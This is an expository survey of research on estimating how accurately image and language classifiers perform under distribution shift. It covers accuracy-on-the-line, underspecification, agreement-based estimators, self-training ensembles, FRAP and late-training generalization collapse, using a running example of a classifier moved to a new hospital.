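In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted held-out accuracy against accuracy on new data for more than 3,000 models. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by its most similar training examples, to large neural networks, and they differed in training time and amount of training data. On many datasets the points fell close to a single line, a pattern known as accuracy-on-the-line.

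The line is straight only on a stretched scale. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line on ordinary axes could hold over a limited range at best. Miller and colleagues therefore convert each accuracy to its probit, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. Going from 98% to 99% covers about as much of this scale as going from 50% to 60%. The relation is then

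Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + offset

The table gives R², the share of variation in target accuracy (on the probit scale) that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Source data | Target data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a reproduction of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photographs from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
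| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a reproduction of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | The same regions, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

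Where the fit was close, training a model for longer or on more source data changed both its accuracies, but the model stayed on the same line.

Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple theoretical case. Two equally common classes form bell-shaped clouds of points with spread σ, and a linear classifier draws a boundary midway between them, at distance s from each centre. Its accuracy is Φ(s/σ). If a shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the spread by γ, the accuracy becomes Φ(αs/γσ), so

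Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy)

All such classifiers lie on the same line, whatever their boundary. The shift may also move the centres in a random direction, but in a high-dimensional space that direction is almost parallel to any given boundary, so this movement hardly affects accuracy.

This derivation fails if the spread grows more in some directions than in others. The line should therefore break down when researchers add noise of equal strength in every direction to photographs, because the photographs' own variation is very unequal across directions. Miller and colleagues found an R² of only 0.44 for such noise on CIFAR-10, but 0.93 when they gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs.

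### A line ranks models but does not give their accuracy

Suppose hospital B has two classifiers, with held-out accuracies of 90% and 95% at hospital A. If it knows that models lie on a rising line, it should choose the second. But it can't say how accurate either will be unless it also knows the slope and offset. With an offset of zero, two different slopes give:

| Held-out accuracy | Target accuracy, slope 0.8 | Target accuracy, slope 0.5 |
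|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84.7% | 73.9% |
| 95% | 90.6% | 79.5% |

Both lines could have an R² of 1. Assuming that accuracy carries over unchanged means assuming a slope of 1 and an offset of 0. The lines Miller and colleagues found did not follow that diagonal.

Each pair of source and target distributions has its own slope and offset, and Miller and colleagues used target labels to fit both. A hospital with enough labels to do the same could measure its classifiers' accuracy directly. Methods based on agreement-on-the-line try to estimate the slope and offset from unlabelled data instead.

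An R² near 1 can make even the ranking look more certain than it is, because R² depends on how widely the models' accuracies vary. Suppose the target accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale. With an R² of 0.99, a model with a target accuracy around 85% would typically lie about 1 point off the line. With the wildlife models' R² of 0.536, it would typically lie about 8 points off. A 1-point error is small when the models range from 40% to 95%, but it can reverse the order of two models whose held-out accuracies are 94.5% and 95%.

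Researchers also use the line as a baseline. If a training method raises target accuracy only by raising held-out accuracy, its models move along the line. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether the models lie above it. For a similar reason, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes the part of language models' scores that in-domain performance predicts before comparing their results on different shifted test sets.

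Models pretrained on other data sometimes follow a different line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10 stayed on the CIFAR-10 line, but ImageNet networks that classified the CIFAR-10 photographs without further training did not. On the wildlife photographs, pretrained networks followed a separate line even after further training. A hospital that compares a pretrained classifier with one trained from scratch may therefore be comparing models that follow different lines.

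### The exception at a new hospital

The most important exception for hospital B is Camelyon17, the tissue dataset from WILDS, where Miller and colleagues found no precise trend. Among models with 95% held-out accuracy, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (random guessing) to 95%. An estimate based on held-out accuracy alone would be the same for all of these models, so it would be at least 22 points off for some of them.

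The variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each kind of model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation. Heavy data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images, reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it. Miller and colleagues suspect that part of the variation arises because images from the same slide or hospital are similar, which makes a large test set behave like a much smaller one.

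Twenty labelled images from the new hospital would usually be enough to tell the best of these models from the worst, since the best would get about 19 right and the worst about 10.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, offer an explanation for this kind of variation. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models with equally good held-out accuracy. For example, if cell shape and stain colour each predict tumours with 95% accuracy at hospital A, one network may learn to use shape and another to use colour. If hospital B uses a different stain, the first may still score 95% while the second does no better than chance. The procedure selects only for accuracy at hospital A, where both networks score the same, so the random seed, which sets the initial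 weights and the order of the training examples, can determine which one the developer gets.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict between source and target. In their example of a conflict, a skin-cancer classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may reflect information that isn't otherwise in the image, so the most accurate model on the source data has to use them. Every well-trained model would then fail in the same way on unmarked skin. Under underspecification, some models with top held-out accuracy do well on the target and others don't.

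A developer can distinguish a structural conflict from underspecification by training the same network several times with different seeds and running stress tests, which measure performance on data chosen to expose a particular weakness. If all the copies do equally badly, a structural conflict is likely. If their stress-test results vary widely while their held-out accuracy stays the same, the training procedure is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every area they tested, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

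Some stress tests need no target labels. Hospital A could recolour its own images and count how often each network changes its answer, since recolouring doesn't affect whether the tissue contains a tumour. This would expose the network that relies on colour, but only if someone thought to test colour.

### When higher held-out accuracy means lower target accuracy

Underspecification makes held-out accuracy uninformative about target accuracy. Teney, Lin and colleagues, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where higher held-out accuracy went with lower target accuracy. They took ten networks that the creators of the WILDS version of Camelyon17 had trained with different seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and between one and ten epochs, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Among classifiers built on the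 same network, those trained for more epochs tended to have slightly higher held-out accuracy and lower accuracy at the new hospital.

The held-out accuracies fell in a narrow range, and the pattern was visible in some plots only when they were enlarged. Teney and colleagues therefore trained another 24,000 last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed the members of each group to rely on different features. Their held-out accuracies covered a much wider range. In several plots, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with held-out accuracy and then fell, so the most accurate classifier at the new hospital was not the most accurate at the old ones.

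They then showed how a study could miss this. They kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical band, with similar held-out accuracies and very different target accuracies, as an earlier large study had reported for the same data. The differences between networks hid the downward trend within each one. Many studies also keep only the models with the best held-out accuracy, which removes the models that could reveal a trade-off.

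Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations in four of the five other datasets they tried. In one, a language model sorted the abstracts of scientific papers from a later period into 172 subject categories. Another was an artificial dataset in which the background helps to identify the bird in the training images but not in the test images. Target accuracy there was measured on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model did worst on, so an inverse correlation is unsurprising. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how common inverse correlations are. They expect positive correlations under mild shifts and inverse ones under more severe shifts, where more of the features a model has learned become misleading.

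### Subsets where the line reverses

Across models, accuracy on a whole target dataset can also rise with held-out accuracy while accuracy on some groups of its images falls. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method that searches for such groups. It records which target images each model classifies correctly, then looks for a subset of a given size on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their held-out accuracy.

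Their main example uses wildlife photographs from a camera at a new location. Across the models, the correlation between held-out and target accuracy was 0.89 for all 6,122 photographs, but −0.77 for a selected 1,000 (about 16%). The next table shows the largest subset of each dataset for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

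| Target data | Size of subset | Correlation, all data | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, one hospital | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Photographs (VLCS) | 30% | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, another hospital | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife photographs | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
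| Sketches (PACS) | 6% | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

In two of these rows the rank correlation is positive, and for the 1,000 wildlife photographs in the main example it is only −0.22, although Salaudeen and colleagues write that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged. The chest X-rays give much firmer evidence. For a subset of 50,000 (70% of the images), the correlation was −0.83 and the rank correlation was −0.87.

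A search for subsets with a negative correlation could find some by chance, because each model makes some mistakes that other models don't. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues searched using one group of models and calculated the reported correlations on models left out of the search. The reversal persisted. For chest X-rays, it persisted even when the two groups had entirely different architectures, though it was weaker. Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full data. The reversals therefore arise mostly because the better models tend to get the same images wrong.

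But the size of a subset can make this pattern look more common than it is. Suppose one model is right on 90% of the images and another on 70%. Both are right on 65% of the images, only the better model on 25%, only the worse one on 5%, and neither on the remaining 5%. If we discard the images that only the better model gets right, 75% of the data remain. On these, the better model scores 87% and the worse one 93%. The order reverses on 75% of the data, although the worse model is right and the better one wrong on only 5% of the images.

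Wrong labels could also produce a repeatable reversal. If a healthy X-ray is labelled "abnormal", a better model is more likely to call it healthy and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation because the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong. That was true of most datasets, but for chest X-rays the correlation fell as low as −0.44 at some subset sizes. The test is also weak, because weaker models often get the mislabelled images that produce a reversal "right", so those images need not be among the ones with the most errors.

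OODSelect needs target labels, so hospital B could not use it to check in advance whether its patients resemble such a subset. The selected X-rays are also hard to describe in clinical terms. For example, 68% of them belonged to a category of pleural disease, compared with 61% of all the X-rays.

### Measuring the shape of the representation

Other measurements on source data might rank models better than held-out accuracy does. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, examine the features a network computes just before its last layer. The images of one class form a cloud of points in the space of these features. Effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud spreads, with most weight on the points that matter for separating classes. A second measure, utility, is low when the network has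 compressed the clouds in ways that barely help separate the classes. Low values of both suggest that the network relies on a few features specialised to its source data.

Chou and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with many settings and tested them on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Across five architectures, the correlation between effective dimension and accuracy on the new classes ranged from 0.68 to 0.95. For accuracy on the source data, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.76.

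Chou and colleagues then tested the measures on published ImageNet networks that come with an older and a newer set of weights, where the newer set always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. Across 14 architectures and nine new datasets, the two geometric measures picked the better set in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). The paper reports 37% for held-out accuracy, but that figure appears to include architectures for which the geometric measures did not pick a set. In the same 126 comparisons, held-out accuracy would have been right about a third of the time. However, the geometric measures favoured the older weights in 13 of the 14 architectures, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 67% of the comparisons. The test is therefore weaker evidence for the geometric measures than against held-out accuracy.

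The new datasets also had new classes, so Chou and colleagues trained a new last layer for each dataset on labelled examples before measuring accuracy. When they tested the CIFAR-10 networks without retraining, on corrupted images of the original ten classes, held-out accuracy was the best predictor, but not a reliable one. Hospital B's task is closer to this second test, because it has the same two classes as hospital A's and no labels for retraining.

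## Benchmark tests of estimates from agreement between models

Researchers have tested whether they can estimate accuracy from how often two models agree, because measuring agreement, unlike fitting an accuracy line, doesn't require target labels. The simplest method uses the rate at which two networks disagree as the estimate of their error.

### Two networks with different seeds

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and training images but different random seeds. On new images from the source distribution, the rate at which the two networks disagreed was about equal to each network's error rate. This is surprising because two networks that are each wrong on 20% of images could disagree on anywhere from 0% of images, if they make identical mistakes, to 40%, if they never err on the same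 image. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported a similar equality in 2020, but for networks trained on separate sets of labelled images. One might expect networks trained on the same images to agree far more often.

They did agree slightly more often. These are averages over 100 networks, each trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| What differs between the two networks | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
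| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training images only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

When the networks shared training images, their disagreement rate was about 3 percentage points lower than their error rate. In other settings the error rate was up to 1.3 times the disagreement rate, so two networks that disagree on 20% of images might each be wrong on 26%.

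### Why disagreement can equal error

Jiang and colleagues trace the equality to calibration. The calibration they need is that of the ensemble, meaning all the networks that the training procedure could produce with different seeds. Suppose a share q of these networks label a certain image "tumour". Two networks picked at random disagree on it with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

If the ensemble is calibrated, then among all the images that a share q of the networks classify as "tumour", a share q show a tumour. A random network is wrong with probability 1 − q on the images that show a tumour, and with probability q on the remaining share, 1 − q. Its error rate on the whole group is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which equals the disagreement rate. Since the two rates are equal for every value of q, they are equal for the whole dataset.

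With q at 80%, both rates are 32%. They match for the group but not for single images, because a network is wrong 20% of the time when the image shows a tumour and 80% of the time when it doesn't. The networks also share exactly half of their mistakes, which is the condition given earlier for two classifiers' agreement to equal their accuracy. Calibration is therefore one way real networks could meet that condition.

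Now suppose only 60% of these images at hospital B show a tumour. The networks' predictions don't change, so disagreement stays at 32%, but the error rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80% = 44%. The accuracy estimate is therefore 12 points too high.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular because it requires the ensemble to be calibrated on the data in question. Checking this requires labels from those data, which would give the error directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think calibration may be a safe assumption on source data.

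Kirsch and Gal also show that the proof needs only one network. The expected disagreement is one minus the sum of the squared predicted probabilities (1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32 in the example), so a single calibrated network that outputs 80% and 20% would give the same figure. Disagreement between seeds is therefore related to average confidence and relies on the same kind of assumption.

They then tested the assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10, which adds photographs from ImageNet. Yet the gap between error and disagreement stopped growing, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. Error and disagreement therefore do seem to be related in a regular way, but calibration doesn't explain the relationship.

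Jiang and colleagues ran a first test under distribution shift, using photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, error and disagreement roughly matched in nine of the twelve combinations of source and target domains. The exceptions were photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

### Agreement-on-the-line

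Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, do not assume that agreement equals accuracy. They look at how agreement changes between source and target, and use this to estimate the line on which the models' accuracies lie. For every pair of networks they measure agreement on held-out source images and on target images, convert both to the probit scale and plot one against the other. They observed three properties:

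- Where the networks' accuracies lie close to a line (R² of at least 0.95), the agreements of pairs lie close to a line too.
- In those cases the two lines have nearly the same slope and offset.
- Where the accuracies fit a line poorly (R² of at most 0.75), so do the agreements.

The table compares the accuracy line with the agreement line for each shift.

| Target data | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | Offset, accuracy | Offset, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
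|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | −0.228 | −0.239 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | −0.289 | −0.266 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| Satellite images (fMoW) | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
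| Tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 |

Nobody has explained why the lines match. Accuracy-on-the-line does not explain it, because the accuracies of nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and other older methods follow the same line as neural networks' accuracies, but their agreements generally follow a different line. Jiang and colleagues' argument about calibration does not explain it either, because the lines also match when agreement is measured between networks of different architectures.

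### From the line to an estimate

In the simpler of Baek and colleagues' two methods, the user measures each network's accuracy on held-out labelled source images, then measures how often each pair of networks agrees on source images and on target images. The user fits a straight line to these agreement rates on the probit scale, then applies its slope and offset to a network's source accuracy to estimate its target accuracy.

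For example, a network that classifies the satellite images might have a held-out accuracy of 60%, which is 0.253 on the probit scale. The agreement line gives 0.954 × 0.253 − 0.121 = 0.121, or an accuracy of about 55%. The accuracy line, which requires labels to fit, gives 0.952 × 0.253 − 0.163 = 0.078, or about 53%. The agreement line's estimate is off by less than 2 percentage points, whereas assuming that accuracy stays at 60% would give an error of about 7 points.

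The second method also uses how often the network in question agrees with each of the others on the target. For two networks h and h′, it assumes that

average target accuracy = target agreement + slope × (average held-out accuracy − held-out agreement)

with every term on the probit scale. The bracket measures how far agreement misses accuracy on the source data, where labels exist, and the method applies the same correction, scaled by the slope, to the target. Suppose two classifiers are both 90% accurate on hospital A's images and agree on 88% of them, and the slope is 0.9. If they agree on 80% of hospital B's images, their average accuracy there comes out at about 83%. Each pair of networks gives one such equation and each network has one unknown accuracy, so three networks are enough to solve for all of them. With more, the method takes the best fit.

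Baek and colleagues compared the second method with older ones. For the confidence methods, they reported the better of the results with and without temperature scaling, a choice that someone without target labels couldn't make. These are average errors in points:

| Target data | Agreement line | ATC | Difference of confidences | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
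| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered saturation | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| Cell microscopy (RxRx1) | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 8.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 6.8 |
| iWildCam | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

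Baek and colleagues report errors of 2 points or less on datasets where the line holds. This is true for six of the eight datasets, nearly true for ImageNet-V2, and not true for CIFAR-10.2. On these eight, the line's advantage over ATC is mostly small, but it is larger for networks that do badly on the target data, whose accuracy ATC tends to get wrong. Raw agreement gave much worse estimates than the line, with errors of up to 9 points.

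A developer with a single network can use its checkpoints in place of other networks. Baek and colleagues saved predictions throughout one training run on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, and fitted the line to the agreements between checkpoints. The estimates followed target accuracy during training with average errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2, somewhat larger than with independently trained networks. The method therefore takes unusually little compute for choosing a checkpoint without target labels.

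### What the fit can tell the user

Fitting the agreement line requires no target labels, so a user can calculate its R² before deciding whether to trust the estimate. Baek and colleagues regard this as the method's main advantage, because users of other methods get no comparable warning.

On the evidence so far, a poor agreement fit is a useful warning. In the main comparison, the two shifts with a poor agreement fit were also the two where accuracies strayed from their line, and errors there were around 5 points. One was Camelyon17, the case most like hospital B's. Despite the R² of 0.23 there, the simple method would give an estimate of about 76% for every network that scored 95% at the old hospitals, although their true accuracies varied widely. But a poor fit doesn't show which method to use instead. The agreement method was still the most accurate of those tested on Camelyon17, while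 on iWildCam plain average confidence did slightly better, with an error of 4.5 points.

The agreement line can give a wrong estimate even when both lines fit well. On CIFAR-10.2, both fit almost perfectly, but the agreement line is steeper. For a network with 95% held-out accuracy, it gives an estimate of 87.6%, while the accuracy line gives 83.6%. Baek and colleagues compared the slopes in 1,000 random groups of ten networks and found a clear difference on only one of six shifts, CIFAR-10.2, but comparisons of ten networks could miss smaller differences. On ImageNet-V2, the 95% range for the difference in slope was −0.07 to 0.06.

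Even a perfect agreement fit shows only that the agreement line exists, and cannot prove that the accuracy line does. Agreement does not depend on the labels, so under a concept shift accuracy could collapse while the agreement line and its R² stayed exactly the same. The second property is an empirical pattern in the shifts that researchers have examined.

The shifts examined may also have been easy. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten estimators, including agreement-on-the-line, on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. It measured how closely the ranking by each estimator's scores matched the ranking by true accuracy. Most estimators did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had relied on heavily, but most failed on natural shifts such as new camera locations, backgrounds or groups of people. These results carry extra weight because the benchmark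 was designed to compare existing methods rather than promote a new one.

### Foundation models and the source of diversity

Instead of training networks from scratch, many developers now briefly fine-tune a foundation model, a large network already trained on broad data, for their task. Copies fine-tuned from the same foundation model may stay so similar that they make the same mistakes on the target. They would then agree too often there, and the accuracy estimates would be too high.

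*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making the copies differ. The first starts each copy with different random weights in the last layer, the second shuffles the training examples differently for each copy, and the third trains each copy on a different random tenth of the data. In the image tests, only a new last layer was trained, on top of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

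All three gave agreements that lay close to a line, but only random last layers reliably gave the right line. With the other two, the slope was too close to the diagonal's because agreement barely fell from source to target. The next table shows the resulting errors as a percentage of the true score. The question-answering models learned from Wikipedia passages and then answered questions about other kinds of text. The last column covers models that judged how two sentences are logically related.

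| What differs between the copies | CIFAR-10, corrupted | Questions, Amazon reviews | Questions, Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights of the last layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the training data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Choice of training data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

If the true accuracy on corrupted images were 60%, the estimate would typically be off by about 9 points with random last layers and 22 with shuffled data. The R² would not reveal the difference, since the wrong line can fit as closely as the right one. The choice mattered far less for networks trained from scratch. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, disagreement matched error most closely when the models were trained on different data, the approach that failed here.

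More recent work on language models also suggests that changing the seed can add little diversity. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined two judges (language models that grade other models' answers) trained from the same base model with different seeds. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

Another option is to combine copies of different foundation models. When networks from the GPT, OPT and Llama families were fine-tuned for the same language task, their accuracies fell on a common line, and their agreements followed it closely. This was not obvious beforehand, because image models with different pretraining often follow different lines. However, models from different families do not necessarily make independent mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing them hardly reduced the share of false claims that both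 models accepted.

The tests used random last layers and, for the language tasks, several base models. On question answering, the agreement method's errors were between 2% and 6% of the true score, while ATC's were between 4% and 24%. On images, ATC did better on ImageNet-V2 (3% against 8%), but the agreement method did better on four sets of pictures of everyday objects in different styles, where its errors were 13% to 18%. These comparisons included only shifts on which the agreement line had an R² above 0.95. So even on shifts that passed the recommended check, the method's error reached 18%, which is more than 12 percentage points for a model that is 70% accurate.

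In the paper's tests, the method did not reliably predict the accuracy of foundation models without any fine-tuning. The paper advises users to combine agreement with other ways of monitoring a model.

### Training an ensemble to find the mistakes

The methods so far use existing networks, whereas *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* trains new ones to disagree with the classifier where it is wrong. It first trains an ensemble on the labelled source images. When the ensemble's majority vote on a target image differs from the classifier's answer, the method marks the image as a mistake and uses the vote as a provisional label. It then trains the ensemble again on the source images and, with a small weight, the provisionally labelled ones. After five rounds, the share of target images left unmarked is the estimated accuracy.

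Suppose the classifier is right on 650 of hospital B's 1,000 images. If the ensemble marks 310 of the 350 mistakes and wrongly marks 20 correct answers, 670 images are left unmarked and the estimate is 67%, 2 points too high. The 40 missed mistakes raise the estimate by 4 points, and the 20 false alarms lower it by 2.

The paper proves that the estimate will be close if three conditions hold on the target data. The ensemble must rarely be wrong where the classifier is right. It must keep disagreeing with the classifier on the images already marked. On the classifier's remaining mistakes, its members must either be right or disagree among themselves. The ensemble can therefore expose a mistake without predicting the correct label. For example, if hospital B's images include a kind of lesion that no network was trained on, the ensemble can still expose the classifier's mistakes on those images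 if its members' predictions vary.

The conditions don't restrict the type of shift, but checking them requires target labels, as checking calibration does. On one pair of digit datasets where labels were available, ensemble members were wrong on 3.4% of the images that the classifier got right, and agreed with it on only 0.7% of the marked images.

The paper tested two kinds of ensemble on 59 source-target combinations. The first consists of networks with different initial weights. The second consists of successive checkpoints from domain-adversarial training, which trains a network to represent source and target images similarly. The table compares both ensembles with average confidence and with an earlier method that trains one network to disagree with the classifier as much as possible. Errors are in points.

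| Target data | Average confidence | Single disagreeing network | Ensemble, different initial weights | Ensemble, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40.4 | 8.5 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Office objects | 5.4 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 35.3 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Wildlife photographs | 38.8 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Product reviews | 29.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

The domain-adversarial ensemble's estimates were off by at most 3.5 points on average on every benchmark. It ranked first on all of them except the wildlife photographs, where it came second. The class frequencies there differed between the training and target images, and making the two sets look alike then tends to match animals of one species with animals of another. The paper recommends different initial weights in such cases, but on the digits that choice would have raised the error from 2.3 points to 16.4.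 The user therefore needs to know something about the target's class frequencies before choosing the initial weights.

### A second opinion from a foundation model

All of these ensembles are trained on the same source data as the classifier, so they can make the same mistakes. In June 2026, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* introduced FRAP, which uses a foundation model that was not trained on the source data. This model, either CLIP or the similar SigLIP, is used to compare each target image with the class names.

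CLIP's raw similarity scores translate into nearly equal probabilities for every class, so FRAP rescales them with a temperature. It uses the temperature that brings CLIP's probabilities on the target images as close as possible to the classifier's, a step that requires no labels. It then averages the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident. The image's score is the probability that a class drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities matches one drawn independently from this average. FRAP then applies a threshold to the scores, setting the threshold on source data in the same way as ATC.

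For instance, the classifier might give a tumour a probability of 90%. If the foundation model gives it 70%, the blend is about 81% and the score is 0.75. If the foundation model gives it 30%, the blend is about 64% and the score falls to 0.61. With a threshold of 0.7, the classifier's answer would be presumed correct in the first case and wrong in the second.

Across 18 target datasets, FRAP's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.5 points with CLIP and 7.3 with SigLIP. The best older method, a version of Confidence Optimal Transport with a threshold, was off by 6.7 points, and ATC by about 8.5. Raw disagreement between networks was the worst of all the methods, at 14.9 points. FRAP with CLIP led the optimal transport method by only 0.2 points, and each came first on six datasets.

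Further tests in the same paper show that this result depends little on the foundation model's predictions. Taking CLIP's answers as the correct labels gave an average error of 10.3 points. Replacing the foundation model's output with random numbers gave 8.1, a little better than ATC. Using CLIP's output instead of random numbers lowered the error by about 1.6 points. The learned temperature did not always help. With SigLIP, a fixed temperature cut the error from 7.3 points to 5.7, lower than any figure in the main comparison.

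The errors behind these averages also vary widely between datasets. On natural variants of CIFAR-10, which are ordinary photographs of animals and vehicles, FRAP with CLIP was off by 2.1 points, while every older method was off by at least 7. On handwritten digits, FRAP with CLIP was off by 12.4 points, while average confidence was off by 2.0. The paper attributes such failures to the limits of the foundation model and leaves open how to choose a suitable one. Its test data included satellite pictures but no medical images, so the results don't show directly how useful CLIP's predictions on lymph-node tissue would be to hospital B.

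## Long training experiments: test accuracy collapses while training accuracy stays perfect

The methods so far estimate a finished classifier's accuracy on new data. During training, a network's accuracy on new examples can also change without the training curve showing it, even when those examples come from the same distribution as the training data.

### Grokking and what can follow it

The best-known case is grokking, in which a network learns its training examples perfectly but does badly on test examples until, after much more training, its test accuracy rises sharply. Power and colleagues described the effect in 2022 in networks that learned small tables of arithmetic. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, regard it as an edge case with little bearing on practical training. They note that it mostly occurs on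 small algorithmic datasets, and that to produce it on other data, researchers had to start training with greatly inflated weights. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that it occurs even in linear regression, and that training settings can lengthen or remove the delay.

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, kept training a network long after it had grokked. They trained it on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, 100 of each digit, and tested it on 10,000 others. The network had three layers of weights, with 200 units in each hidden layer, and they multiplied its initial weights by eight to induce grokking. Training ran for ten million steps, or two million passes through the training images, and took about 11 hours on one graphics card.

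Training accuracy rose sharply after about 100 steps and levelled off between 10,000 and 100,000. Test accuracy rose quickly after about 100,000 steps and peaked at a million. By ten million steps it had fallen to about 50%, while training accuracy was still 99.2%. Prakash and Martin call this late fall anti-grokking.

In February 2026 Prakash and Martin reported the same pattern in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. They also repeated the digits experiment with initial weights multiplied by four. The table gives average test accuracy in each phase.

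| Network | Before generalizing | After generalizing | During the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, initial weights × 4 | 49% | 89% | 62% |
| Addition modulo 113 | 40% | 97% | 68% |

The networks lost much of their ability to generalize, but their test accuracy stayed well above chance, which is 10% on the digits and less than 1% on the sums. The figures don't support the claim in the researchers' February paper that test accuracy collapses "back to chance".

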